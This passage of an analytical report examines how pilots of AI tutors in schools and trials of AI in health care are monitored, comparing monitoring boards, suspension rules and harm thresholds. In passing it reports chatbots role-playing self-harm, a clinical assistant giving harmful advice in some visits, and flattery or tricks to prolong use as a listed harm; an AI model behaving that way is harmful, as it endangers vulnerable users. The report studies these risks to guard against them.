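It is unclear whether pupils have begun to use the tools in trials. The government had said that testing under teacher supervision would start in the summer of 2026, but in July its programme page, *AI Classroom Tutors*, still listed the programme as being in the "discovery" phase. Companies and their partner schools were to improve the products over the coming year. The trials to measure learning were still to come, as were the benchmarks, a set of standard tests meant to ensure that the underlying AI meets minimum requirements before schools try it. If companies test prototypes on pupils before the benchmarks are ready, the main safeguards will be the supervising teacher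 and the education department's product safety standards.

At the end of the pilot phase, suppliers will report on how their prototypes affected pupils and teachers. They keep the rights to these prototypes and hope to sell the finished products, so they have the same conflict of interest as a drug company that reviews its own interim results. The government also plans its own trials through a publicly funded testing programme for schools, which should make the final evidence more trustworthy. But neither the tender nor the programme page provides for an independent group to see results while a pilot is running.

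Kenney reports that Susan Acland-Hood, the education department's most senior civil servant, told a parliamentary committee that the government would evaluate the tools carefully and drop the idea if it "does not work". This commits the government to stopping if the tools bring no benefit, but it does not define "work". It also does not cover a tutor that raises average marks but harms a few children. A public delivery date, set before the first trial, will also make it harder to conclude that the tools have failed.

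She described the tutors as a supplement for use outside the classroom, such as homework support. The Tutors' Association, which represents private tutors and tutoring companies, objects that there might be no educator present when a child uses one. Its president, John Nichols, doubts that even a teacher in the room could follow every conversation, and asks what happens if a child reveals abuse or self-harm to the software. His association has an interest in the matter, since the tools would compete with its members, but the plan does have a gap, because a supervised pilot cannot show how safe the tutor is when a child uses it in the evening with no adult nearby. The companies would have to test home use separately, with fewer pupils and a person on call to respond.

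### Did New York have new evidence?

The Vital City essay argues that New York's policy rests on politics, because between March and September the science of AI and education did not change and no notable incident occurred in the city's schools. The mayor's account mostly supports this. When a reporter asked how the city had moved from the March guidance to a moratorium, he credited the responses of parents, pupils and educators. He also said he had yet to see a study showing benefits for younger pupils, other than company-sponsored research, but he did not indicate that he had learned this recently.

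The claim still goes a little too far. BetaNYC notes that in August the *Washington Post* reported on a study of more than 50,000 staged conversations in which chatbots would still role-play self-harm with users. This finding supports the ban on companion chatbots, which the city's announcement did not explain, but it is little evidence about a mathematics tutor. Officials had also learned, or at least admitted, that they knew little about the AI in their own classrooms. Mamdani said that AI had entered many school products "sometimes without meaningful guardrails or oversight". Schools need to know which AI tools they use in order to monitor them, so a school system that cannot list its tools has a good reason to pause, whatever the research on learning shows.

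The research available in September would not have settled the matter. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that some studies found AI tutors improved learning, while others linked AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking. The trial at 19 universities didn't come out until November and involved much older students. The Vital City author, who would give older pupils more access to AI, admits that this preference isn't based on science either.

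Officials may also have good grounds to stop a programme even without evidence of harm. Pupils cannot easily refuse a tool that is part of the lesson, and under the March guidance a teacher could have introduced one without asking any parent. A moratorium lets families refuse such tools collectively, and voters can remove the officials who impose it. "You signed petitions. You filled our inboxes. Government listened," Council Member Rita Joseph told parents at the press conference.

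This argument has limits. The most active parents may not speak for the rest, since their petition had about 1,500 signatures in March in a system with roughly 800,000 pupils. Families who wanted the tools lost them too. Supporters of AI education say the ban deprives pupils of skills they will need after graduation, as Gould (2026) reports in *NYC students face AI ban in new school year*. Lack of trust is therefore a stronger reason for a pause with an end date than for a permanent ban. It also justifies New York's decision better than the one in Los Angeles, where the elected board found out afterwards.

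Officials should say why they are stopping a pilot. If a tool has harmed pupils, its developer can try to fix the fault and show that the fix works. If parents don't trust the programme, better test scores may not win them over, and the school system will have to agree with them on who checks the tools and who can refuse to use them.

### Are the pupils test subjects?

The New York pilots remain in dispute. In October the parents' campaign AIM for NYC published a petition, *Cancel the High School Pilots*, which says "our high school kids are not guinea pigs for big tech". The campaign had earlier complained about the lack of metrics for judging the tools, among other things. On 16 October the privacy campaigner Leonie Haimson attacked the choice of products in *Problematic ed tech products now approved for use for NYC schools*. Martina Meijer, a teacher in an allied union group, told Mills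 Rodrigo that teenagers needed protection too, because they are "extremely vulnerable" and even adults use chatbots as free therapy.

The petitioners have a point about consent. Schools apply to join the pilots. The city promises to send guidance to the families of pupils in participating classes, but its policy page does not mention asking their permission. In a study that required ethics review, parents would normally have to agree.

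The best reply is that pupils were already test subjects. Samuels reminded reporters that schools used AI last year too, with no cap on numbers or minutes and hardly any record of the results. Compared with that, 20 minutes of supervised mathematics practice is a modest risk. But this reply holds only if the city learns from the pilots. Unless it measures where pupils stand before classes start and compares them with similar classes, pupils will take the risk and the city still won't know whether the tools help.

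In England, the Tutors' Association is uneasy that the programme targets disadvantaged pupils and wants smaller tests before a national launch. Leaving these pupils out would be worse, since the tools are meant for them and results from wealthier schools might not apply. But their families are the least able to pay for a human tutor if the software teaches badly, which is a reason to start small and check the results early.

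Cancelling the New York pilots would end the risk to those 50,000 pupils, at least in class, but the city would then have to decide next year's policy with little more evidence than it has now. A proper evaluation would address the complaint about metrics. The city could address the complaint about consent only by letting families refuse and giving their children an equally good lesson without the tool.

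## What monitoring have trials of AI in care used?

Medical researchers usually write down before a trial who will watch for harm, so their plans can be compared, unlike the school programmes' plans. Two recent trials of AI have independent monitoring boards. One tested an assistant for clinicians in Kenya, and the other is to test a chatbot for heart patients in India. A Korean trial of a voice coach for athletes has no board but has detailed rules for suspending the study. Published accounts of two American trials of mental health chatbots describe monitoring by the research team and mention no board.

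Trials of AI in care are rare. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 4,609 medical studies of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Only 19 were prospective randomised trials with real-world data.

### The board in the Kenyan trial

Penda Health runs private primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and no medical degree. Penda built an assistant called AI Consult into its electronic patient records. As an officer fills in a record, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the entries and returns advice with a green, yellow or red signal, where red means a critical concern. The officer decides whether to follow the advice.

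*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the assistant in 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, rather than patients, to work with or without it, because what an officer learned from using it with one patient could affect how she treated the next. The officers saw 9,691 patients who had agreed to take part. About 38% of those in the main analysis were under 18.

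The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients whose officer had the assistant (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The odds were higher with the assistant before adjustment and lower after it, probably because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the comparison group.

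Research assistants from outside Penda phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. A study physician reviewed suspected adverse events with the lead investigator, and a panel of six Kenyan family doctors then decided whether the AI assistant had caused them. The monitoring board received a report of every serious event within 48 hours of the investigators learning of it. It also held scheduled reviews, including an early one after the first 1,000 patients had enrolled, and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the product fell outside its remit, which made this outside scrutiny more important.

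The patients had 33 serious adverse events, of which 27 were hospital admissions and six were deaths. The reviewers attributed none to the assistant. In the AI group, 14 patients died or went into hospital, compared with 17 in the comparison group.

The researchers set no formal rule for stopping early for benefit, reasoning that the assistant advised clinicians and did not manage patients itself. This offers limited reassurance, because advice still affects patients when clinicians follow it. More importantly, the researchers had not specified in advance how they would judge whether care with the assistant was at least as safe as care without it, a gap they acknowledge. A recommendation to stop for harm would have rested largely on the board members' judgement.

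Fast enrolment also limited what the early review could prevent. At the trial's average pace, the first 1,000 patients would have enrolled in about nine days, but each had to be followed for 14 days. Unless the researchers had paused enrolment, about 1,600 more patients would have joined before the outcomes of the first 1,000 were complete.

A settings error in the trial's records system gave some officers in the comparison group access to the assistant, which affected 45 visits before the team corrected it. This fault had no close parallel in drug research. A board that reviews an AI trial therefore needs to know who actually had the software as well as who was supposed to have it.

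### Harmful advice and unharmed patients

A review of old records found that AI Consult gave actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits. Sivanathan and colleagues repeat the figure but wrongly describe the study as prospective. For the study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of doctors examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. Penda was then using the first version of the tool, which gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. The doctors judged 115 of its responses potentially harmful, 37 of them seriously. Unsuitable medicines were the most common problem, followed by failure to mention an important possible diagnosis.

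The 7.8% rate therefore comes from an older tool than the one in the randomised trial. In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and rated 42 of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The two rates are not directly comparable because the trial's experts reviewed only advice that came with red alerts.

In the 2024 records, officers appeared to follow the harmful advice at least partly in 67 of the 115 cases (58%). By the researchers' count, they acted on only 22% of the helpful advice. A follow-up check found no patients harmed by the bad advice.

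This is partly because potentially harmful advice often does no visible damage. A child who takes an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold will usually recover on schedule, and leaving out a possible diagnosis matters only if the patient has that disease. The follow-up check was also fairly weak. Penda's own quality team reviewed follow-up records and incident reports, which might not include a patient who got worse and went to another hospital.

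The assistant also prevents mistakes. The doctors who reviewed the 2024 records found safety concerns in 37% of the officers' notes as they stood before the AI gave advice. In 118 visits, the advice led the officer to remove some or all of the risk. A trial that compares two groups measures only the net effect, so if an assistant injures a few patients and saves a few others, the two groups may have the same number of treatment failures.

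Even without such offsetting, the trial was too small to reveal occasional injuries. Suppose officers act on harmful advice in 4.6% of visits, as they did in 2024, and one in 50 of those patients suffers a treatment failure as a result. Among the 4,693 patients in the AI group, this would add about four failures to the hundred or so that occur anyway, a difference too small for the trial to detect. For deaths and hospital admissions, the trial's confidence interval ran from 70% lower odds with the assistant to 94% higher odds. Simulations run after the trial suggested that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

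Improvements in care may also not show up in patient outcomes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the second version of AI Consult, which runs in the background. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. But when staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Patient safety reports included no case in which the advice had actively caused harm.

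Most of the people who wrote that study worked for Penda or OpenAI, both of which had an interest in the result. They classed it as quality improvement but still got approval from an ethics committee and several Kenyan authorities.

Their account also shows how much the results depend on who reviews the cases. When Penda introduced the first version of the tool, its quality team audited 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess. If 7.8% of responses had been harmful by that team's standards, the chance of finding none would have been about 1 in 3,000, or about 1 in 12 if the team would have counted only the serious concerns. The company's reviewers and the later panel therefore probably judged harm differently, although the way officers used the tool may also have changed.

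The later panel may have been wrong. One member was responsible for 10 of the 37 serious ratings, and a second look suggested that many of them were judgement calls. Still, a clean audit by the organisation that built the tool is weak evidence of safety. A monitoring board would do better to have outside reviewers check a sample of the advice, and to agree with them beforehand on what to count.

### What would suspend a trial

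The Indian trial has a numerical rule for its first safety review. Salini, Ajee and colleagues (2026), in *Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications*, plan to enrol 800 adults after heart bypass surgery at a hospital in Kochi. Half will use a chatbot called Smart CABGuard for about 24 days after they go home. It asks about their symptoms every day, while a wearable device records their heart rhythm, and a nurse reviews the alerts and decides what to do. The trial will test whether this reduces unplanned readmissions within 30 days, which now affect about 11% of these patients at the hospital. The researchers plan to recruit from August 2026 to September 2027.

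The researchers are introducing the chatbot in steps. At least ten patients will use it for ten days so that surgeons and nurses can check what it tells patients, and at least 20 will then test whether it is easy to use. In the randomised trial, the first safety review comes when 15 participants have completed 30 days of follow-up. If two or more have died or become dangerously ill because the AI led to delayed or inappropriate triage (deciding how soon a patient needs help), the monitoring board will recommend suspending the chatbot and urgently reviewing the protocol. The board will also review safety reports when a quarter, half and three-quarters of the participants have enrolled.

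The trial splits patients equally between two groups, so only seven or eight of the first 15 are likely to be assigned to the chatbot, and the rule could easily miss a dangerous system. The rule also requires someone to decide that the triage caused the harm, which is as hard to judge from a single case as it is in a drug trial.

A second measure in the protocol avoids part of this difficulty. The researchers will record a possible AI error whenever the system raises no high-risk alert in the 48 hours before a serious complication or readmission, or repeatedly raises high-risk alerts about a patient who turns out to be fine. They can count these cases without deciding what caused the illness, and the board will see them at its meetings.

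The plan's uneven monitoring could still mislead the board. Patients with the chatbot wear a heart monitor and answer questions daily, while the comparison group mainly gets four short phone calls. The team will probably find more irregular heartbeats in the chatbot group even if they are equally common in both, so deaths and readmissions will be a fairer comparison. The plan could also delay help when a patient stops answering. The system sends a reminder after 48 hours, and a nurse calls after 72, so a patient too ill to respond could wait three days for that call unless the heart monitor raises an alarm first.

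The Korean researchers wrote more rules but appointed no board. *Development and validation of a voice-based conversational artificial intelligence coaching agent* (Back, Choi and Youn, 2026) describes a planned trial of a coach that analyses an athlete's voice for tension and teaches skills such as paced breathing. For four weeks, half of 86 elite athletes will use the coach and the other half will listen to a wordless relaxation recording. The participants are adults who compete regularly, so they are not a vulnerable group in the usual sense, but they may have what Luna calls a layer of vulnerability, since many athletes fear that admitting to anxiety could damage their careers.

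The researchers say they have no monitoring board because the trial is small and takes place at a single centre, the coaching is brief and non-invasive, and they plan no interim analysis of whether it works. These reasons are consistent with the FDA's advice on small, low-risk studies. The university's ethics committee and a study psychiatrist do the work a board would do.

The lead researcher must suspend enrolment and all sessions on the day that any of these occurs:

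- a second alert at the highest level, at which staff immediately call the athlete's emergency contact
- a suicide attempt or suicide by any participant
- a psychiatric hospital admission, or another serious adverse event, that the psychiatrist thinks may be related to the study
- confirmation that the software missed a message that should have raised an alert at the highest level.

The lead researcher then has 24 hours to notify the ethics committee, which must approve any restart.

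This rule is stricter than the Indian one in that a suicide attempt suspends the study whatever its cause and whichever group the athlete is in. The researchers cannot continue while they debate whether the coach was responsible. The fourth condition also counts a dangerous failure even if nobody was hurt. To find such failures, a clinician will reread a random 10% of sessions, along with every session from the week before a serious alert or adverse event. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers must show that the software detects at least 95% of the most serious messages in a test set.

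The people who apply these rules also run the study, which is a weakness. The lead researcher and the psychiatrist review the accumulated safety data together at least once during enrolment and again at the end, and the ethics committee relies on what they report. This seems proportionate for 86 healthy adults over four weeks, but it would be harder to defend for patients who are already ill, or for a company testing its own product. A pilot with vulnerable people needs both a board, which the Kenyan trial had and the Korean study lacks, and fixed harm thresholds, which only the Korean study has. A threshold is of little use if the people who want the pilot to continue decide whether it has been crossed.

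### Staff who read the conversations

In mental health trials, a chatbot's replies can do harm within minutes, long before a monitoring board next meets. Researchers have relied on software filters and on staff who read the conversations.

Woebot is a mental health app whose original version chose from replies that people had written in advance. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, compared it with a version that used generative AI. All the researchers worked for Woebot Health, which made the app. In October 2023 they enrolled 160 adults for two weeks, 81 with the generative version and 79 with the original. They excluded people who had attempted suicide in the past year or reported suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent.

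The safety plan included guidelines for stopping the trial after a serious event related to the study. The researchers did no interim analyses, which they said was because the trial was exploratory, and they do not mention a monitoring board. They monitored adverse events through the app's conversations and questionnaires, and found none that were serious or caused by the app. This is limited reassurance, because even if 3% of users were to suffer a serious event, there would be roughly a 1 in 12 chance of seeing none in a group of 81.

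A filter checked every message for signs that users might hurt themselves or others. It withheld these messages from the language model and offered the user a list of helplines. It flagged at least one message from 20 of the 81 people who had the generative version, even though the trial had excluded those at highest known risk. The trial therefore tested the model together with its filter, and it shows little about how the model would have answered a suicidal user whom the filter missed.

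After the trial, the research team read all 2,207 replies the AI generated. None broke the team's rules against giving medical advice, making diagnoses, using offensive language or answering off-topic questions. But when one user reported feeling hungover, the app replied that this can mean "having a good time and creating memories". The team called the reply undesirable but passed it because no rule covered it. The same reply could harm someone with a drinking problem. Because the team did the full review after the trial, it could help only later users.

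The team that tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, intervened during the trial. The 210 adults had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, so they were closer to a vulnerable group than the athletes. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, 106 people had access to the chatbot and used it, while 104 in a comparison group did not have access. Almost three-quarters of the users were receiving no other treatment. The university's accounts list the conditions that qualified people for the trial but not who was excluded.

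According to a summary by Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts. They also corrected the chatbot 13 times after inappropriate responses, such as medical advice. Michael Heinz, who led the study, said the team had to be ready to intervene "possibly right away". Neither account mentions a monitoring board or a rule for stopping the whole trial.

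After eight weeks, depressive symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among users with depression, and symptoms improved more in all three groups of users than in the comparison group. But clinicians supported the chatbot throughout the trial. Staff stepped in 28 times for 106 users, and nobody knows what would have happened if they had not. A health service that offered the chatbot without such staff would be using it in a way the trial did not test, and Heinz himself said that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

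The staff's interventions also cannot be used to compare harm between the two groups. People on the waiting list had no chatbot to confide in, so the team was less likely to learn of any suicidal thoughts they had. A board would have needed the same questionnaire or interview for everyone to find out whether the chatbot made such thoughts more or less common.

Closer supervision is possible in a very small study. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a test of AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, with 100 patients who had booked urgent care appointments. A physician supervised every conversation and could halt it. Reading every conversation becomes impractical in larger pilots. The generative version of Woebot produced about 27 AI-written replies per user in two weeks. At that rate, the maximum of 50,000 pupils in New York's high school pilots would receive nearly 1.4 million replies in two weeks.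 A pilot of that size has to rely on filters and samples, and someone outside the company should check how much they miss.

### The people these trials left out

Four of the five trials enrolled only adults. The Kenyan trial included children, with a guardian's consent and, from the age of 12, the child's own agreement. It excluded people whose impaired mental capacity prevented them from consenting and people who needed emergency treatment. The Indian trial excludes patients with severe cognitive impairment or a terminal illness, and those without a smartphone. In the Korean trial, athletes cannot take part if they have recently been diagnosed with a serious mental illness and take medication for it.

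Such exclusions are reasonable in early research, but they limit what a good safety record can prove. Sivanathan and colleagues argue that tests of diagnostic AI often remove the urgent and ambiguous cases in which a mistake would be most dangerous. The five trials have a similar gap for the most dependent users. None took place in a care home or a social work service, and a resident with advanced dementia could not have joined the Kenyan or Indian trial.

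Their monitoring methods would not transfer easily either. The Kenyan researchers learned of many problems by phoning patients or their families, but a resident who has forgotten a conversation with a chatbot cannot report that it frightened her. Someone who knows her would have to notice that she was eating less or avoiding the lounge. In social work, a family may never see an AI tool's summary of their case, so they could not report that it left out a sign of abuse. Reviewers would have to compare a sample of summaries with the original notes.

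| Trial | Participants | Independent board | Rule for suspending or stopping | Who checks for harm | Harm reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, Kenya | 9,691 clinic patients, including children | Yes, with an early review after 1,000 patients | No formal rule for benefit; board could recommend stopping for harm | Outside research assistants, a study physician, six family doctors and the board | 33 serious events, none attributed to the assistant |
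| Smart CABGuard, India | 800 adults after bypass surgery (planned) | Yes, with a first review after 15 participants | Suspend the chatbot if two or more die or become dangerously ill because of its triage | Nurses, researchers and the board | No results yet |
| Voice coach, Korea | 86 elite athletes (planned) | No, with written reasons | Suspend the study after specified alerts or events | Lead researcher, study psychiatrist and ethics committee | No results yet |
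| Woebot, United States | 160 adults, excluding those at high risk of suicide | None mentioned | Guidelines for stopping after a serious event related to the study | The company's research team | No serious events |
| Therabot, United States | 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder | None mentioned | None mentioned | The university's research team | 15 interventions over safety and 13 corrected responses |

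## Which harms should a pilot count, and how is a threshold set?

The suspension rules for the Korean and Indian trials both use a harm threshold, which is a preset number or kind of harmful events that triggers a review, pause or stop.

Setting a threshold takes six decisions. In the invented example below, a care company gives a talking companion device to 100 residents with dementia and compares them with 100 similar residents without one.

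| Decision | In the example |
|---|---|
| Define the harm | A resident cries, shouts or tries to leave for more than ten minutes, whatever the cause |
| Grade its severity | Mild if reassurance ends it, moderate if she misses a meal or needs medication, serious if she is injured |
| Choose the denominator | Residents with at least one moderate or serious episode in a month |
| Estimate the rate without the tool | 20%, from the comparison group and from records made before the pilot |
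| Decide what excess is tolerable | Less than 5 percentage points |
| Fix the response | At 5 points, the monitoring board reviews the episodes within a week; at 15 points, staff switch the devices off until the board has decided |

As in a drug trial, the definition covers harms whatever their cause, so staff who like or dislike the device do not have to decide whether it caused a bad night.

The example has two thresholds because small groups vary a lot by chance. Even if the device made no difference, the group using it would have at least five more distressed residents than the comparison group about one month in five. Switching the devices off each time would soon end the pilot for no reason, but a review takes little effort. Chance alone would produce an excess of 15 only about once in 200 months. However, if the device distressed an extra 10% of residents, the excess would reach 15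 in only about a quarter of months. A threshold that rarely gives a false alarm in a group this small will also miss a good deal of real harm.

The same record can look safe or alarming depending on whether harm is counted per reply or per person. Suppose a tutor sends 100 replies to each of 1,000 pupils, and 50 of the replies are harmful. That is one reply in 2,000, but one pupil in 20 if each harmful reply went to a different pupil. Areán, in *Clinical Trials for Generative AI Mental Health Interventions*, lists two safety measures for chatbot trials, the number of conversational errors and the number needed to harm. The second is how many people must use the tool for one more to be harmed than would have been otherwise. It is 1 divided by the excess risk, so an excess of 5 percentage points means one extra person harmed for every 20 users. A pilot needs both measures to track how the software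 behaves and what happens to the people using it.

### One event or a rate

Some events should pause a pilot the first time they happen, such as a chatbot describing a method of suicide to a child, or a pupil disclosing abuse and the alert never reaching staff. Evaluators don't need a comparison group to establish that these are failures. AI is easier to monitor than a drug in this respect, because a stored conversation shows exactly what the software wrote.

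Some harms would occur even without a pilot, so their threshold should depend on how many are expected. Suppose one teenager in 1,000 goes into hospital after self-harm during a school year. The 50,000 pupils allowed in New York's pilots would then have about 50 admissions, or more than one per school week, even if the tools were harmless. Pausing at the first admission would stop the pilots almost at once. Someone should still check whether each admitted pupil had confided in the software, but only a higher rate than among similar pupils outside the pilots would suggest that the tools were increasing admissions. In the Korean trial, with 86 athletes over four weeks, pausing at any suicide attempt is reasonable because the expected number is close to zero.

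Researchers can compare rates of harm only if they look equally hard for it in both groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for trials that compare people with and without AI, calls for using the same instruments in both groups and fixing the harm categories in advance. Its suggested categories include loss of skill, over-reliance and psychological effects. It also advises treating a higher dropout rate in one group as a possible sign of harm. This is useful in social care, where a resident who pushes the device away may be unable to explain why.

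The guidelines separately recommend thresholds for data quality. Researchers would watch completion rates, dropout and suspicious patterns such as identical answers, and set the values at which they review the data, pause enrolment or stop collecting data. A school pilot might pause enrolment if more than 15% of either group missed the end-of-term test. When a threshold is crossed, researchers may no longer be able to tell whether anyone is worse off. This isn't evidence of harm in itself, so the usual response is to repair the data collection while pupils keep using the tool. The exception is a fault in the alert system. If messages about self-harm are not reaching staff, pupils should stop using the tool until the fault is fixed.

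### What small numbers can reveal

If each user has a probability *p* of being harmed, the chance that none of *n* users is harmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate of harm that is still reasonably compatible with no observed harm. Unless the group is very small, this rate is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 300 people use a tool and none is harmed, the true rate could still be about 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

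| People with no event | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 15, as at the first safety review in the Indian trial | 18% |
| 81, as in the generative group of the Woebot trial | 3.6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 4,000, the minimum in England's pilot if every pupil took part | 0.07%, or 1 in about 1,300 |
| 50,000, the maximum in New York's pilots | 0.006%, or 1 in about 17,000 |

These figures assume that staff learn of every event. If they learn of only half, each limit roughly doubles, so a pilot that records no events among 300 people could still have a true rate of 2%.

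The same arithmetic shows how a pause rule will behave before anyone uses it. Take the Indian trial's first safety review, for which Salini and colleagues give two seriously harmed patients among 15 as an example of a reason to suspend. Suppose for the moment that all 15 use the chatbot. The chance of two or more events is 1 minus the chance of none and the chance of exactly one:

P(two or more) = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵ − 15*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁴

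With a true harm rate of 10%, the chance of no events is 0.206 and the chance of exactly one is 0.343. The remaining 0.451 is the chance that the rule would trigger. The next table gives this chance for other harm rates, for a group of eight (about how many of the 15 will have the chatbot), and for a stricter rule that pauses at the first event.

| True rate of serious harm | Two events among 15 users | Two events among 8 users | One event among 15 users |
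|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | under 1% | 14% |
| 5% | 17% | 6% | 54% |
| 10% | 45% | 19% | 79% |
| 20% | 83% | 50% | 96% |

If a chatbot killed or endangered one patient in ten, the two-event rule would fail to pause a pilot with eight users about four times in five. Pausing at the first event would catch such a chatbot far more often, but it would also bring a 14% chance of pausing a chatbot with a true rate of 1%. If the harm is death, that pause would hardly be a false alarm. For a milder harm, such as an unnecessary trip to the clinic, two events would be a better trigger. Whichever number a sponsor picks, it should publish a table like this beside the rule, because readers are otherwise likely to think "we will pause after two serious events" offers much more protection than it does.

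### England's list of harms

*Generative AI* (2025), the Department for Education's product safety standards for AI in England's schools and colleges, already lists harms to look for. The first version covered areas such as filtering, security and privacy. In January 2026 the department added cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. The standards tell suppliers what products should record or avoid, but give no figure that should trigger intervention.

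| Harm | What the department expects of the product | What a pilot could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive: pupils stop thinking for themselves | Give hints before solutions; record when pupils ask it to do the work | Marks on a supervised test without the tool, against similar classes |
| Emotional and social: pupils come to depend on it | Avoid posing as a person; limit and record time spent; flag repeated personal disclosures | A short questionnaire on loneliness and friendships, in both groups |
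| Mental health: distress goes unanswered or gets worse | Detect signs such as talk of self-harm or sudden night-time use; alert the safeguarding lead | Every missed alert, as a single event; distress on the same questionnaire, as a rate |
| Manipulation: flattery, pressure, tricks to prolong use | Do none of these | The share of randomly chosen conversations in which outside reviewers find them |

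The entries in the second column mostly produce logs, which are a poor basis for a threshold on their own. Pupils without the tool have no logs to compare against, so nobody can tell whether 40 signs of distress in a month is high or low. The count also depends on how well the software detects distress. A tutor that recognises veiled remarks will report more distress than one that misses them, so a school that chose the tutor with the lower count would keep the one that is worse at detecting distress. The school could avoid this mistake by sending each tool the same set of invented messages and counting how many it flags.

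Logs are better for spotting individual pupils in trouble. If one child's night-time use spikes, her teacher has a reason to talk to her, even if the spike proves nothing about the tutor. But this monitoring is intrusive. The department wants teachers to see how much personal information a pupil shares without seeing the content. A pilot could similarly give its board only counts and show the conversations only to the staff who have to act on them.

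Developers should also publish a child-development impact plan with outcome measures and review intervals. That plan would contain close to half of what a charter needs, and adding a threshold to each outcome measure would supply much of the rest.

### Why good marks can hide a loss

The easiest thing to measure in a school pilot is how well pupils do while using the tool. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) showed in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* that this measure can be badly misleading. They gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high school pupils access to GPT-4, a model released in 2023, for mathematics practice. One version worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The other was a tutor with instructions meant to protect learning, including hints designed by teachers. In practice, pupils using the ordinary version scored 48% higher than pupils who had no AI, and those using the tutor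 scored 127% higher.

When the researchers then took the tools away, pupils who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had AI. The tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss. A school that tracked only practice marks would have seen success, and no threshold based on those marks could have been crossed. Asking the pupils would not have helped much either, because those who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

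Newer data show the same split on a much larger scale. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) studied ALEKS, a mathematics platform whose owner employs most of the researchers. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to paste. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' odds of answering word problems correctly, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% on supervised tests and rose by 85% on unsupervised ones. The supervised estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 44% fall), but a district that relied on unsupervised scores would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

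Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils over 30 months. After pupils began using AI, their homework marks rose by 18% and their monthly exam marks fell by 20% within six months. The exam loss equals 1.4 standard deviations, or about half that when measured, as is more usual, against variation within a single subject. Even the smaller figure is hard to believe as an effect of AI alone. Pupils chose when to start, and some may have done so because they were already losing interest in school. The differences among users are more convincing evidence, because the losses were concentrated among the roughly 80% who finished homework suspiciously fast, while those who spent as long on it as non-users lost little.

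Other experiments found learning gains with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study a topic and write an essay, and let half of them use AI. On a test taken without AI, the group that had used it scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later the lead was 3.9 points, which chance could explain. Across 14 other studies, the average effect was a gain of 0.19 standard deviations. *StudentBench* (2026) compared newer models with human tutors in the summer of 2026 and found equivalent gains on the GRE, an admission test for graduate school.

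People running a pilot therefore have no reason to assume that AI will damage learning, and most of the experiments suggest that it won't. But the undergraduates who had AI write for them handed in much better essays than the comparison group, and that advantage was gone a week later. Although there were only a handful of these students, the result fits the Turkish and Chinese data. The effect on learning depends on whether the tool explains the work or does it, and evaluators can't tell which happened from marks for assisted work.

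A learning threshold should be based on a supervised test that pupils take without the tool. A loss of 0.10 standard deviations would be a reasonable trigger for review, since it would cancel the gain from a typical school programme. With 800 pupils in each group, the margin of error is also about 0.10. A pilot that assigns whole classes needs considerably more pupils for the same precision, because pupils in the same class resemble each other. Using earlier test scores in the analysis recovers some of the lost precision.

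### Harm that comes late

In the Chinese data, the loss on entrance exams took about two years to reach its full size, longer than any of the pilots in New York or England has been running. Some harms take much longer. In 1939 the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study began testing whether it was possible to prevent delinquency among boys in two Massachusetts cities. Researchers matched 506 boys in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair got help. For about five years, counsellors visited the chosen boys roughly twice a month, arranged tutoring and medical care, and sent many of them to summer camp. A few years after the programme ended, the helped boys had been in trouble with the law about as often as the others.

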